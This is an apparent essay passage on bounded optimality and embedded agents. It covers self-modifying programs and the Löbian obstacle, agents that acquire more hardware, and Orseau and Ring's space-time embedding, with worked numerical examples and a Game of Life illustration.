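This suggests that, despite worries about self-modification, bounded optimality can be defined without explaining how a program can trust its successors, just as it can be defined without explaining how to play chess endgames. If rewriting is useful on M, the best program rewrites itself at the right times and into the right successors. It also avoids rewrites that are traps whenever avoiding them raises its score.

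Critics think a theory of embedded agents should provide that account. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so keeping its goals stable is not fundamentally different from building a successor that shares them. The successor is worth building only if it is more capable, and then the agent can't predict exactly what it will do. The agent must still be able to trust it, a requirement they call Vingean reflection. Similarly, someone visiting a new city plans the driving route in advance and leaves the individual steps for later. An agent might try to avoid the problem by deciding in advance how to react to every possible observation. But the earlier, less capable self would then have to search through all the possible ways of reacting, which far outnumber the possible actions.

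The best-known obstacle comes from mathematical logic. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) analyzed it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, in reply to Orseau and Ring. Their agent has a safe default action. A clever component that the agent does not fully trust suggests a different action, with a proof that it has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if it finds a mistake. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after its built-in proof searcher has proved that the rewrite will raise expected utility.

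Suppose the suggestion is to become a new version with the same design, and write T for the formal theory in which both versions prove things. The old version can't foresee what the new one will do. It knows only that the new version will depart from its own default when it has a proof in T that this is no worse. To approve the rewrite, the old version has to get from "T proves it" to "it is true", so it needs T to contain the principle:

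If T proves φ, then φ

Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. A theory that contained this conditional for every statement would prove that 0 = 1. In the agent's case, T would prove that every action is at least as good as the new default, making the default the worst policy available. If T is instead a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it lacks the conditional for every statement, and the agent can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013.

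Simply granting the trust leads to a different failure. Imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

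There are two partial solutions. The agent can start with a strong theory, T_7, which proves that everything T_6 proves is true, and move down one level with each rewrite, but it runs out of levels after seven rewrites. Alternatively, it can use an infinite sequence of sound theories, in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true. This lets the agent justify rewriting itself indefinitely, but the proofs only cover theorems saying that some checkable condition holds at every time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by step n".

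Bounded optimality can easily rank these agents. If U is 1 when the button gets pressed and 0 otherwise, the agent that presses it immediately scores 1 and the procrastinator scores 0. An agent that refuses every rewrite scores whatever its original code can achieve. Another program on M that rewrites itself on good evidence, without proof, ranks higher if it does better on average. The definition does not require a program to justify its actions, and requiring proof before a rewrite is only one possible design.

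Fallenstein and Soares would disagree that the problem is limited to that design. They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code when an agent needs very high confidence. The button argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, regardless of the details of how the agent works. A system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs has the paradox in almost the same form.

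They also note that choosing the best initial program, which Orseau and Ring describe as the goal of people building an AI, is equally the goal of an AI choosing its next version. This is the critics' best point. By definition, the best program handles its successors as well as M allows. But to identify that program, a designer has to evaluate code that will write further code the designer can't foresee. The designer therefore still has the problem of trust that the program avoids under the definition.

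### Checking instead of trusting

Later work has not removed the Löbian obstacle for ordinary theories. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and instead accepts approximate trust over a limited period.

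In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace proof with statistical evidence. Their system rewrites itself when the evidence shows an improvement on a specified objective, and it limits the total risk of error across the whole series of rewrites. They acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than those of proof, and that such a system has to trade off harmful rewrites, missed improvements and the resources used for testing.

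A program that rewrites itself cannot always replace trust with thorough testing. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a "gate", a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version. They prove that no gate accepts all the real improvements and nothing else if the true score can depend on what a program does over an unlimited time. For any gate, one can construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if not. The result also holds for gates that use randomness, even if they may be wrong up to a third of the time. A gate that demands proof, such as the Gödel machine's, can avoid accepting bad rewrites but rejects infinitely many good ones.

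The guarantee holds again when the score counts only what a candidate does within a fixed number of steps and the list of candidates is finite. The gate can then run them all. The trick candidate fails because it can't finish running the gate within that limit. Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that interact with an environment, under conditions that include a limit on computation per step.

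These conditions are close to those of bounded optimality, in which L_M is finite and M executes a limited number of instructions at each step. For an agent with a finite lifetime in a fully specified environment, a designer could in principle find the best program by testing every program in L_M. But this takes far more computation than any one candidate uses. If a program running on M is evaluating a successor that would use all of M for a year, it cannot simulate that year in advance. It has to accept or reject the successor on less evidence, and neither the definition nor the gate theorem specifies how it should decide.

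Testing within a time limit can also mislead. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs in which each new version solves one more task quickly but gives up on another that its predecessor solved slowly. If the original solves ten tasks, for example, but all too slowly for the test, it scores 0. After five rewrites the score has risen to 5, but the program can solve only five tasks. Whether this is a loss depends on U. If the tasks have a real deadline and the test uses the same one, the slow solutions were worthless and the final program is better. If the time limit was only a convenience for the tester, every rewrite made the agent worse.

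A program can also damage its ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines when an agent can still learn if it adopts every change that it can prove will immediately raise its utility. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that can expand without limit the range of hypotheses it considers may no longer learn anything general from a finite amount of corrective feedback. Under the 1995 definition, this damage counts if it affects the history that U evaluates. A mail sorter that gave up its ability to learn for slightly better accuracy on printed addresses would lose far more when the handwritten letters arrived.

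## Agents that acquire more hardware

A program that rewrites itself is still limited to M's speed and memory. An agent with a bank account or a robot arm can get past that limit by acquiring another computer. For example, the mail sorter might order a faster computer and let it read the addresses from then on. The 1995 definition requires a fixed machine, so anyone who applies it has to decide whether the new computer is part of M or part of the environment, as another object the sorter operates.

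### The new computer as part of the environment

If the designer puts the new computer in the environment, the sorter's actions include ordering the computer and sending it code and data, and the sorter receives the computer's replies as percepts. The world state x_t includes the contents of the computer's memory, and the rule f_e determines those contents at the next step. M doesn't change, so L_M is the same finite list of programs as before. Some of these programs order the computer and use it well, some order it and waste it, and some never order it. The designer scores each program by the history it produces, so a best program exists, as it does for chess.

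The definition places no limit on how much f_e can compute in one time step, so the new computer can be much faster than M. It can also run code that is too large for M's memory, if the sorter downloads the code or writes it out piece by piece. None of this makes any new agent function feasible on M. The purchase instead changes what the sorter's actions achieve: after it sends off the image of an envelope, the right postcode comes back. (Whether the sorter can trust the code it installs there is the problem of trust in successors again.)

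Treating the new computer as part of the environment also avoids some of the earlier problems with heat and tampering, because x_t includes that computer's temperature and memory, though not M's. The designer can model overheating and bit flips from cosmic rays, and can lower U for the electricity the computer uses. Programs that keep it cool and back up its memory will then score higher, without any change to the definition.

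This treatment is less natural for hardware that works closely with the old machine, such as an extra memory chip. M may execute a million instructions in one time step, but it receives only one percept and issues only one action. The model therefore lets a program use the chip only once per step, although a real program could use it at every instruction. The designer can correct this by shortening the time step to a single instruction.

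### A machine that grows

The 1995 definition does not allow M to grow, though most people would say that a computer with an extra memory chip is the same computer with more memory. M is the same function at every step, so no event can produce a new machine or add programs to L_M, the list of candidates. If M has eight megabytes of memory, a sixteen-megabyte program is not in L_M, and buying more memory doesn't add it.

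The designer could avoid this problem by defining M from the start as the largest machine the sorter might own, with the extra parts switched off. When a percept reports a delivery, M records it in a part of the internal state that the program cannot write to, and from then on executes more instructions per step. This is still a fixed function, so the definition applies. But the designer has to know in advance every machine the sorter could acquire and how each one would behave, which is impossible for an agent that might invent new chips. Orseau and Ring avoid this requirement in one of their models by letting the environment determine how much computation the agent gets.

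Letting the machine grow freely would also be a problem, because the agent could then outgrow its environment. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually allows this, since it sets no limit in principle on an agent's capacity. A physical agent cannot outgrow its environment, because its new computers take up part of the same world.

### Three procedures and a faster machine

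Russell and Subramanian's deadline example shows how much a faster machine can be worth. The agent has three decision procedures, r1, r2 and r3, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds on M and yield actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline falls at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, the agent can achieve a value of at most 0.25, which it gets by running r1 and then r2.

On a machine twice as fast, written 2M, the procedures take 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. If the agent runs r1 and then r2, it has r1's answer after 1 second and r2's after 3.5 seconds. The deadline falls between these times with probability 0.25 and later with probability 0.65, so the value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.375. If the agent runs r3 alone, it also has its answer after 3.5 seconds, and the value is 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. The same arithmetic gives the values of the other programs:

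| Program | Value on M | Value on 2M |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| r2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| r3 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| r1, then r2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| r1, then r3 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| r2, then r3 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| r1, then r2, then r3 | 0.25 | 0.435 |

So r1 followed by r2 is a best program on M but not on 2M, where r3 alone beats it. Which programs are best depends on the machine, even when the environment stays the same. The one exception in the table is r2 followed by r3, which ties for first place on both machines. On M it does no better than r2 alone, because r3 would not finish until second 12. If the program had room for only one procedure, the single best choice would be r2 on M and r3 on 2M.

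Now suppose that the agent starts with M and can buy 2M, but that buying it takes b seconds, during which no procedure can run. If the agent then runs r3, it has an answer after b + 3.5 seconds. The value is:

0.7 × (10 − b − 3.5)/10 = 0.455 − 0.07b

Buying the computer gives a higher value than the 0.25 from staying with M if the purchase time b is less than 0.205/0.07, or about 2.9 seconds. A purchase that takes 2 seconds gives a value of 0.315. One that takes 3 seconds gives 0.245, so the agent does slightly better by staying with M. If the new computer belongs to the environment, this is an ordinary comparison between two programs on M, one that orders the computer and one that doesn't.

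The limit of 2.9 seconds applies only if M is idle during the purchase. If the agent can place the order instantly, at no charge, and run r2 on M while it waits, it is guaranteed at least 0.25. The new computer then helps if it can finish r3 before second 10, so the wait must be under 6.5 seconds. With a wait of 4 seconds, for example, r2's answer arrives at second 5 and r3's at 7.5, and the value is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.3.

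A computer can also be useful for more than one decision. In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting example, the environment resets after each letter, so the designer can treat every letter as a separate problem. If the agent keeps the computer for later letters, the designer can no longer do this, though the general definition of bounded optimality still applies. Suppose the purchase takes up all of the first letter's 10 seconds, so the agent earns nothing for that letter. With the purchase, the agent earns 0.455 over two letters, compared with 0.5 without it, and 0.91 over three letters, compared with 0.75.

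### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian considered faster machines themselves, but for a different purpose. They worried that strict bounded optimality was too demanding to allow many general results, so they also proposed a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case version, a program l meets the standard if there is some number k such that, for every rival program l′:

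V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**)

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster or given k times as much memory. The program need not be optimal on M, but on kM it must do at least as well as any program does on M. Complexity theorists similarly ignore constant factors when they compare the running times of algorithms. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine because letting the program run k times longer would not work when the program controls its own running time.

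In the example, r3 alone is not a best program on M, but it qualifies when run on a machine about 9% faster. The program r1 alone never qualifies, because its value cannot exceed 0.2 however fast the machine is.

This comparison runs l on the faster machine and its rivals on M. The standard therefore allows for a given speed-up but doesn't guarantee that the program remains best after one. Running r1 and then r2 meets the standard with k = 1, yet r3 beats it on 2M. The same problem affects the "universal" program in Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper, which they built to cope with any deadline by working through the best choices for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. With these procedures it does nothing at first, then runs r1 twice and then r3. On a machine four times as fast as M, r1 first finishes after 0.5 seconds and r3 after 2.75, so the program scores 0.225 × 0.2 + 0.725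 × 0.7 = 0.5525. This is more than twice the best score on M, but r3 alone scores 0.5775 on the faster machine.

The standard also doesn't determine when an agent should seek a faster machine. The machine kM is free and available from the start, whereas whether buying a machine is worthwhile depends on the delay b.

Russell and Subramanian also speculated that designs meeting the looser standard should be stable over fairly wide variations in the machine's speed and size and in the complexity of the environment. They made exceptions for machines so small that a slight change requires a different design, and for machines powerful enough to compute the classically optimal decision. If this conjecture is right, an agent could often keep its design when it moves to a new computer.

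The three procedures give it some support, since r2 followed by r3 is among the best programs on any machine at least 0.7 times as fast as M. But this depends on ties, which arise because each procedure's quality is exactly proportional to its running time. If r3's actions were worth 0.75 instead of 0.7, r3 alone would be the only best program on 2M but would still not be best on M. On 2M, r2 followed by r3 would then score only slightly less than r3 alone, 0.475 against 0.4875.

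### When the thinking moves to the new computer

Suppose the sorter sends every image to its new computer and carries out whatever instructions come back. In the formalism, the agent is still the old machine, running a short program that forwards messages. The software that reads addresses and decides whether to order more computers is part of the environment, along with the letters. If someone then gives the new computer its own camera and arm and throws the old machine away, the formal agent is dead, in the sense that its actions no longer matter, but the system most people would call the mail sorter still sorts the mail.

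Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an agent's boundary can usually be drawn in more than one reasonable place. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a stick that may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity. A different boundary gives a different agent, and they consider the choice arbitrary. The boundary might also move with time. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains more control and understanding of its environment. A moving boundary would suit a sorter that comes to rely completely on its new computer, but the 1995 definition fixes the boundary for the whole history.

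Russell and Subramanian might not mind this, since they let the observer decide what to view as an agent. But it means that bounded optimality gives no account of who the agent is. This matters most for Demski and Garrabrant's aim of understanding how an embedded agent works. The best program for the old machine could be a few lines long, and someone who studied it would learn only that it helps to ask the other computer, because all the reasoning worth understanding would be inside f_e.

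Theories of what an agent can compute face the same choice. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) defines an agent's abilities as the questions it can answer given a stated set of resources. An agent that only forwards its questions to an outside resource can answer whatever the resource can, so whether it has gained an ability depends on whether the resource was already in the set. Lu sets no limit on time or memory, so a faster ordinary computer adds no abilities. Under the 1995 definition, the same computer can raise the agent's value from 0.25 to 0.455, because answers that arrive after the deadline are worthless.

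The program's value is still well defined, however much of the thinking moves to the new computer. The value depends only on the history of the world, which includes everything the new computer does, even after the old machine is gone, so calculating it doesn't require deciding which machine did the thinking.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. A program that plays video games often shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network, and this step can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. A fixed policy has the same expected return either way, because one can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results. But the best policy and its value can depend on where the boundary is. Theoretical guarantees can also depend on it. Jiang describes one learning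 problem in two ways that the learning algorithm cannot distinguish, and a standard theorem guarantees a return of at least 0.5 under one description but only −0.5 under the other.

Buying 2M works the same way. If the purchase takes 2 seconds, the program that buys 2M and runs r3 on it has a value of 0.315 wherever we draw the boundary. With the boundary around M, no program can do better. With the boundary around 2M from the start, the best value is 0.455, because the agent can begin r3 immediately. But that value applies only to an agent that already owns 2M, so it doesn't help a designer whose agent has yet to buy it. For choosing a program, the boundary therefore belongs around the hardware the agent has when the designer installs the program.

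### Resources for later tasks

An agent with limited computing power has to use some of it to decide what to acquire. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) studies agents that can use limited computational work on their present task or on building resources for later ones, such as chess endgame tables, software libraries and saved notes. Sunehag uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed allowance of outside information. "Grind" is success that takes a great deal of work. A useful resource lets the agent later do with little work what would have taken a lot before.

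Like the 1995 definition, this theory keeps the machine fixed. The agent's stored state changes, and it can contain programs, data and unfinished computations. A library can count as part of that state or as an external resource, and using it takes work in either case. Sunehag requires each comparison to use a single boundary between agent and environment, because the choice of boundary can change the answer. For example, people who say that a language model knows something may mean its trained weights alone or the whole workflow around them.

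To judge whether a resource is worth having, Sunehag compares complete plans for the next H tasks. A plan's cost includes the information supplied from outside, the work of acquiring resources, the work of doing the tasks and maintaining the resources, and the storage used. It also includes the work of deciding what to build. In the simplest case, a resource costs C to acquire and κ per task to keep, and saves Δ units of work per task. If all these costs are in the same units, acquiring it pays when:

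H × (Δ − κ) > C

A resource that takes 100 units to acquire and 1 per task to keep, and saves 5 per task, breaks even after 25 tasks. But it may become useful less often. If it saves one unit on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has saved only 10 units after 1,000 tasks, and the total upkeep, at any constant rate, eventually exceeds the savings. Sometimes letting a resource fail and then restoring it uses fewer units than preventing the failure. If it would be lost on one task in fifty and restoring it takes 200 units, preventing the loss is worth less than 4 units per task.

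The 1995 definition would favour the same plans if U included the same penalties and the designer's prior contained the same tasks. Sunehag's formulas also show why a resource is worth acquiring, which the definition alone does not. Using them still requires information about the future, since Sunehag assumes that the later tasks are fixed in advance or follow a computable rule.

The hardware that minimises total work can also differ from the hardware that finishes soonest. Sunehag cites Toby Ord's analysis of groups of AI agents working in parallel on the benchmark SEC-Bench Pro. Ord estimated that four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model generates) in total as one agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen needed about twice as many as four. If four agents divide the work evenly and each runs at the same speed as the single agent, they finish in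 half the time, not a quarter. Four computers running one agent each are therefore worth less than the single machine, four times as fast, that asymptotic bounded optimality supposes when k = 4. They may still be worth buying when there is a deadline, even though they do more work in total.

Sunehag adds that resources help agents pursue many different goals, so an agent's skill at acquiring them does not show that it serves its users. Bounded optimality carries a related risk. If U counts only sorted letters, the best program will keep buying computers as long as they improve the sorting, even if someone else needs those computers more.

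## Putting the program inside the world

The designer must redefine the actions, the percepts or the boundary of M each time the 1995 definition is applied to a computer that overheats, loses bits to cosmic rays or orders a second processor. A more general remedy is to treat the computer as part of the environment, like the desk under it, so that the same laws move the letters and run the program. The designer still picks one program from a finite list and judges it by what happens afterwards. "Program-level optimality" is a convenient name for this broader standard, which applies whether or not the machine is separate from the environment.

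### Giving the world access to the memory

In Russell and Subramanian's equations, the current states of the world and of the agent's memory already determine the next state of both. Suppose M runs a copy of the program stored in memory, so that i_0 = l. Substituting the percept and the action into the other equations then turns the whole model into a single function:

(x_(t+1), i_(t+1)) = F(x_t, i_t)

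In the 1995 model, the joint transition function F allows memory and world to affect each other only through actions and percepts. To put the memory inside the world, we drop this restriction and let F be any function of the two states. The temperature in x_(t+1) can then depend on what the processor was doing, and a cosmic ray in x_t can flip a bit in i_(t+1) whatever the program is.

M no longer appears as a separate item, because the workings of the processor are part of F. An environment E now consists of a starting world state and a joint transition function, and the designer's prior p covers environments of this kind. The value of a program is:

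V(l, **E**) = the sum, over every E in **E**, of p(E) × U(the joint history that E produces when the memory starts as l)

U can now depend on the agent's own state, so a designer who cares about wear on the processor can include it. A best program still exists, because the memory has only finitely many possible starting contents. Laurent Orseau describes the idea in much the same way in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He considers a block of memory on a computer or robot in a realistic environment and asks which initial configuration of its bits is best for the expected future.

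Once the program is inside the world, its value no longer depends on the agent function alone. Russell and Subramanian could define the agent function of a program and a machine without mentioning a particular environment. Now the same program may respond differently to the same percepts in two worlds, for instance because one has a strong magnet next to the memory. The proof that programs with identical actions have identical values also fails, because F depends on the contents of the memory as well as the action.

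This can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose the mail sorter has to remember one bit, which decides between two bins, and each stored copy of the bit independently has a 10% chance of flipping before the sorter uses it. One program stores the bit once. Another stores it three times and takes a majority vote, which lowers its value by 0.02 because of delays. In the 1995 model no bit can flip, so the programs are worth 1 and 0.98. With the joint transition function, the single-copy program is worth 0.9. The vote is wrong if at least two copies flip, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The voting program is therefore worth 0.972 − 0.02 = 0.952, and the designer should choose it.

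### The environment returns the next program

Orseau and Ring start from their equation for an agent that rewrites itself, in which the code π_t outputs an action and its own successor. They then weaken the agent's control over the successor. The code only proposes a next program, written π′_(t+1). The environment takes the action and the proposal, and returns an observation and the program that the agent will actually run, π_(t+1). Orseau and Ring call this a space-embedded agent, because its code and memory take up space in the environment. Its value is:

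V(π_t, h) = the sum, over every a_t and π′_(t+1), of π_t(a_t, π′_(t+1) | o_(t−1)) × the sum, over every o_t and π_(t+1), of ρ(o_t, π_(t+1) | h, a_t, π′_(t+1)) × [γ_t u(h′) + V(π_(t+1), h′)]

The history h now includes the proposed and actual programs, and h′ is the same history extended by one step. As before, the best agent is the starting program π_1 with the highest value. If the environment never changes the agent's program, it always returns the proposal unchanged, and the equation reduces to the earlier one. In a world with cosmic rays, the environment usually returns the proposal unchanged but occasionally flips a bit. In a world with technicians, it sometimes returns a program somebody else wrote.

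The separate action and observation are now superfluous. Since the environment has access to the agent's whole memory, the proposal can contain the commands to the motors, and the next program can contain the readings from the camera. Orseau and Ring therefore drop both symbols. If h stands for the history up to and including π_t, the equation becomes:

V(h) = the sum, over every π′, of π_t(π′) × the sum, over every π_(t+1), of ρ(π_(t+1) | h, π′) × [γ_t u(h′) + V(h′)]

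This model is less realistic than the 1995 definition in one respect. A separate device with unlimited computing power produces the agent's output immediately, so a space-embedded agent never runs out of time to think, although tampering can destroy it.

In return, the agent can in principle predict changes to its own code, such as its operators installing more efficient software. According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can do this. Outsiders could submit new code to a Gödel machine with a proof that the code is better, but this covers only changes that the machine checks and accepts.

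An environment with access to the code can also reward programs differently even when they behave alike. For any agent π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives π a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other agent a reward of 1. The environment only has to compare the agent's code with a stored copy of π. So no agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. Adding an unused line to the code of π raises the reward from 0 to 1 in this environment, although under the 1995 definition it would change neither the agent function nor the program's value.

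The result rules out a program that is best in every environment, but there is still a best program for any given prior. Suppose the designer has N candidates and believes the environment punishes exactly one of them, with equal probability for each. Every program then has value (N − 1)/N, so all of them are tied for best. Under a prior that favours simple environments, as AIXI's does, a long program usually loses even less expected value this way, because an environment that punishes only that program has to contain a description of it. If the shortest description takes a million bits, the environment's weight is roughly 2^(−1,000,000) at most. An environment that punishes a whole class of programs, such as all those longer than a megabyte, can be much simpler and so have more weight.

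### The environment runs the program

The device that computes π_t(π′), the probability that the current code makes a given proposal, is still outside the world. On a real computer, the world does this work, since the processor obeys the same physics as everything else. Orseau and Ring therefore replace π_t(π′) with another probability that belongs to the environment, ρ′(π′ | h):

V(h) = the sum, over every π′, of ρ′(π′ | h) × the sum, over every π_(t+1), of ρ(π_(t+1) | h, π′) × [γ_t u(h′) + V(h′)]

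Now ρ′ describes how the environment runs the program, and ρ describes what else the environment does to it. There is no longer any reason to keep these apart, so Orseau and Ring merge them into a single probability for the next program given all the earlier ones, which they again write as ρ. The final definition is:

V(π_1, …, π_t) = the sum, over every π_(t+1), of ρ(π_(t+1) | π_1, …, π_t) × [γ_(t+1) u(π_1, …, π_(t+1)) + V(π_1, …, π_(t+1))]

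π* = argmax, over all programs π_1 of at most n bits, of V(π_1)

In space-time embedding, the environment stores the program and also provides the computing time. Fallenstein and Soares restate the value without the recursion, as the expected total discounted utility if the first program is π_1 and ρ determines everything after that.

The definition needs no time limit, because ρ determines how far a calculation gets in one step. If the processor is slow, the calculation will probably have barely advanced in the next state. The definition also needs no separate machine, because ρ now includes M, the rule for getting from one memory state to the next. It needs no action channel, because any bit of memory may affect any other part of the world, including the wires that lead to the motors.

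The designer still has to limit the length of the starting program. Orseau and Ring explain that the best program for an unknown environment might otherwise be infinitely long. They interpret the limit as the number of bits that the programmers are ready to use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that a finite environment would not need this limit. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits, so one of them must have the highest value.

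After the first step, the program can be any length that the environment allows. If the mail sorter buys a memory chip, the later programs get longer, and nobody has to decide whether the chip is part of M. Orseau and Ring consider it an advantage that an agent in this model can improve the physical device it runs on.

They also warn that the notation may be misleading once the program is running, because the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear. The later π_t are then just the part of the world that u evaluates, which can be the whole world. For example, a designer who cares about sorted letters can let the later π_t include the letters, although π_1 still has at most n bits.

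Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. One of the tapes starts out with the agent's program on it. The machine uses that tape like any other working memory, without a special interface or a second computer.

This model handles the overheating agent without a separate heat channel, but the designer still needs a ρ that includes heat. The program that idles before taking its prize and the program that multiplies useless numbers start as different strings of bits. If ρ is realistic, the idle program gets the prize, while the busy one heats the processor and gets nothing. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a mixture that gives every computable environment some weight and favours those that fit what people know. Such a mixture includes leaks that nobody has thought of, though perhaps with very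 little weight.

### A heart among gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate their definition with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Some patterns move under this rule. One of them, the glider, has five live cells and reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps.

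The agent starts as a square of n cells whose states the designer can choose. If n = 400, the square measures 20 by 20 and has 2^400 possible starting patterns. The cells outside may be in any state. One part of the pattern is the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart keeps its shape and 0 after that. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

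Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells. Each live cell has three live neighbours, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block lasts forever if nothing touches it. Some collisions with a glider destroy it. Suppose a single glider arrives on such a course at step 100, from the north-west with probability 0.7 and from the south-east with probability 0.3. The designer counts the first 1,000 steps equally and ignores the rest. For protection, the designer can add eaters, which are patterns of seven live cells that destroy a glider arriving in the right position and then return to their original shape.

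| Starting pattern | Expected survival in steps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Block alone | 100 | 0.10 |
| Block with an eater to the south-east | 370 | 0.37 |
| Block with an eater to the north-west | 730 | 0.73 |
| Block with both eaters | 1,000 | 1.00 |

If both eaters fit in the square without disturbing the block, the last pattern is optimal. This calculation involves no percepts, actions or separate machine. The cells only follow their rule, though we might describe the eater as noticing a glider and responding to it. The 1995 definition could not express this goal directly, because U does not depend on the agent's internal state, which includes the heart.

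A larger square could contain a working computer, since the Game of Life can simulate any computation. If the gliders were less predictable, the best pattern might have to learn where they come from. Orseau and Ring expect survival may require sophisticated and intelligent behaviour if the square is large enough. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, or the designer may choose a different goal, such as the number of live cells in the entire grid.

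The Cartesian split can reappear here as a special case. Lewandowski and colleagues, who also use the Game of Life as an example, study an automaton that occupies part of such a world. They prove that it is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory, in an environment it can only partly observe, if its internal state and inputs together determine its internal state some fixed number of steps later. For a 20-by-20 square, the inputs would have to include all 84 surrounding cells to determine the state one step later, and 176 cells to determine it two steps later.

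These inputs differ from ordinary percepts because a glider that enters the square can overwrite what is there. The equivalence also applies to a fixed region, so it doesn't cover a heart that drifts out of that region.

### Mortality, generality and self-reference

Orseau and Ring's objection that Russell's definition makes the agent immortal is weaker than it sounds, since a designer can represent death by making the agent's actions irrelevant. Orseau makes a similar concession in an interview with MIRI, where he says that an agent in the traditional framework can predict that an anvil will "kill" it if its sensors and motors are part of the environment and only its brain is outside. He considers that framework quite safe as long as we assume that the brain is unbreakable, never ages, and is not affected by drugs, heat or magnetic waves. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may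 compute differently from how it expects to. Orseau expects advanced AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to crack and modify them, and notes that source code is even easier to tamper with than a brain.

Keeping M separate does little harm for a chess computer in a cool, locked room, and it makes the analysis much easier. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework might count as a step backward from Russell's for narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks). It hides the loop of percepts and actions, which makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. In the deadline example, where the machine is separate, three running times and three quality scores were enough to show that the best program is worth 0.25. With space-time embedding, the designer would first have to work out those running times from a probability distribution over the contents of memory.

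Some critics told Orseau that the framework is too general, because it applies to any block of bits and loses the idea of an agent that deals with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied in MIRI's interview that even a stone has inputs and outputs, if we describe it as ignoring its inputs and keeping its outputs constant. An AI system might also copy itself and spread its parts over many computers and robots, which would make it hard to identify as a single agent. Others found the framework too difficult to use, and Orseau attributed the difficulty to the real world rather than to the framework.

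Orseau and Ring also claim to avoid a problem of self-reference. An embedded agent's computation affects its environment, so an agent that calculates the consequences of its actions would have to include the consequences of the calculation. Predicting how hot the processor will get, for example, heats the processor. Orseau and Ring calculate the value of every starting program from outside and select the one with the highest value, without specifying how an agent should handle self-reference. The selected program then handles it to whatever extent is best in its environment.

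This works as a definition because calculating V(π_1) is not an event in the world that ρ describes. But someone has to do the scoring from outside that world, so the problem returns when an agent has to choose its own next version, as in Fallenstein and Soares's analysis.

### What can be proved

Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. They do not elaborate, but a short proof supports their objection.

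For any assignment of numbers between 0 and 1 to starting programs, however arbitrary, there is an environment in which those numbers are the programs' values. The environment reads π_1 and, with probability equal to the assigned number, moves to a state with utility 1 forever. Otherwise it moves to a state with utility 0 forever. If the weights γ of the steps that follow add up to 1, V(π_1) equals the assigned number. An excellent chess program could therefore have value 0 in an environment where a blank memory has value 1. The definition alone implies nothing about which programs are good or what good programs have in common.

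The 1995 definition implies slightly more, because the environment can't respond differently to two programs until they act differently. But here too, most of what can be proved depends on assumptions about the environment. Russell and Subramanian could prove theorems about mail sorters because they assumed separate episodes, deadlines of a known kind, and decision procedures with known running times and qualities.

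Orseau and Ring admit that we "greatly lack insight" into ρ. Their example of what we would need to know is that our universe allows intelligent agents to last a long time, partly because of their protective skulls. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* praises the framework for covering every way of embedding an agent and every way an agent might evolve, but concludes that it can't be the basis of a solution because it provides no way to compute ρ.

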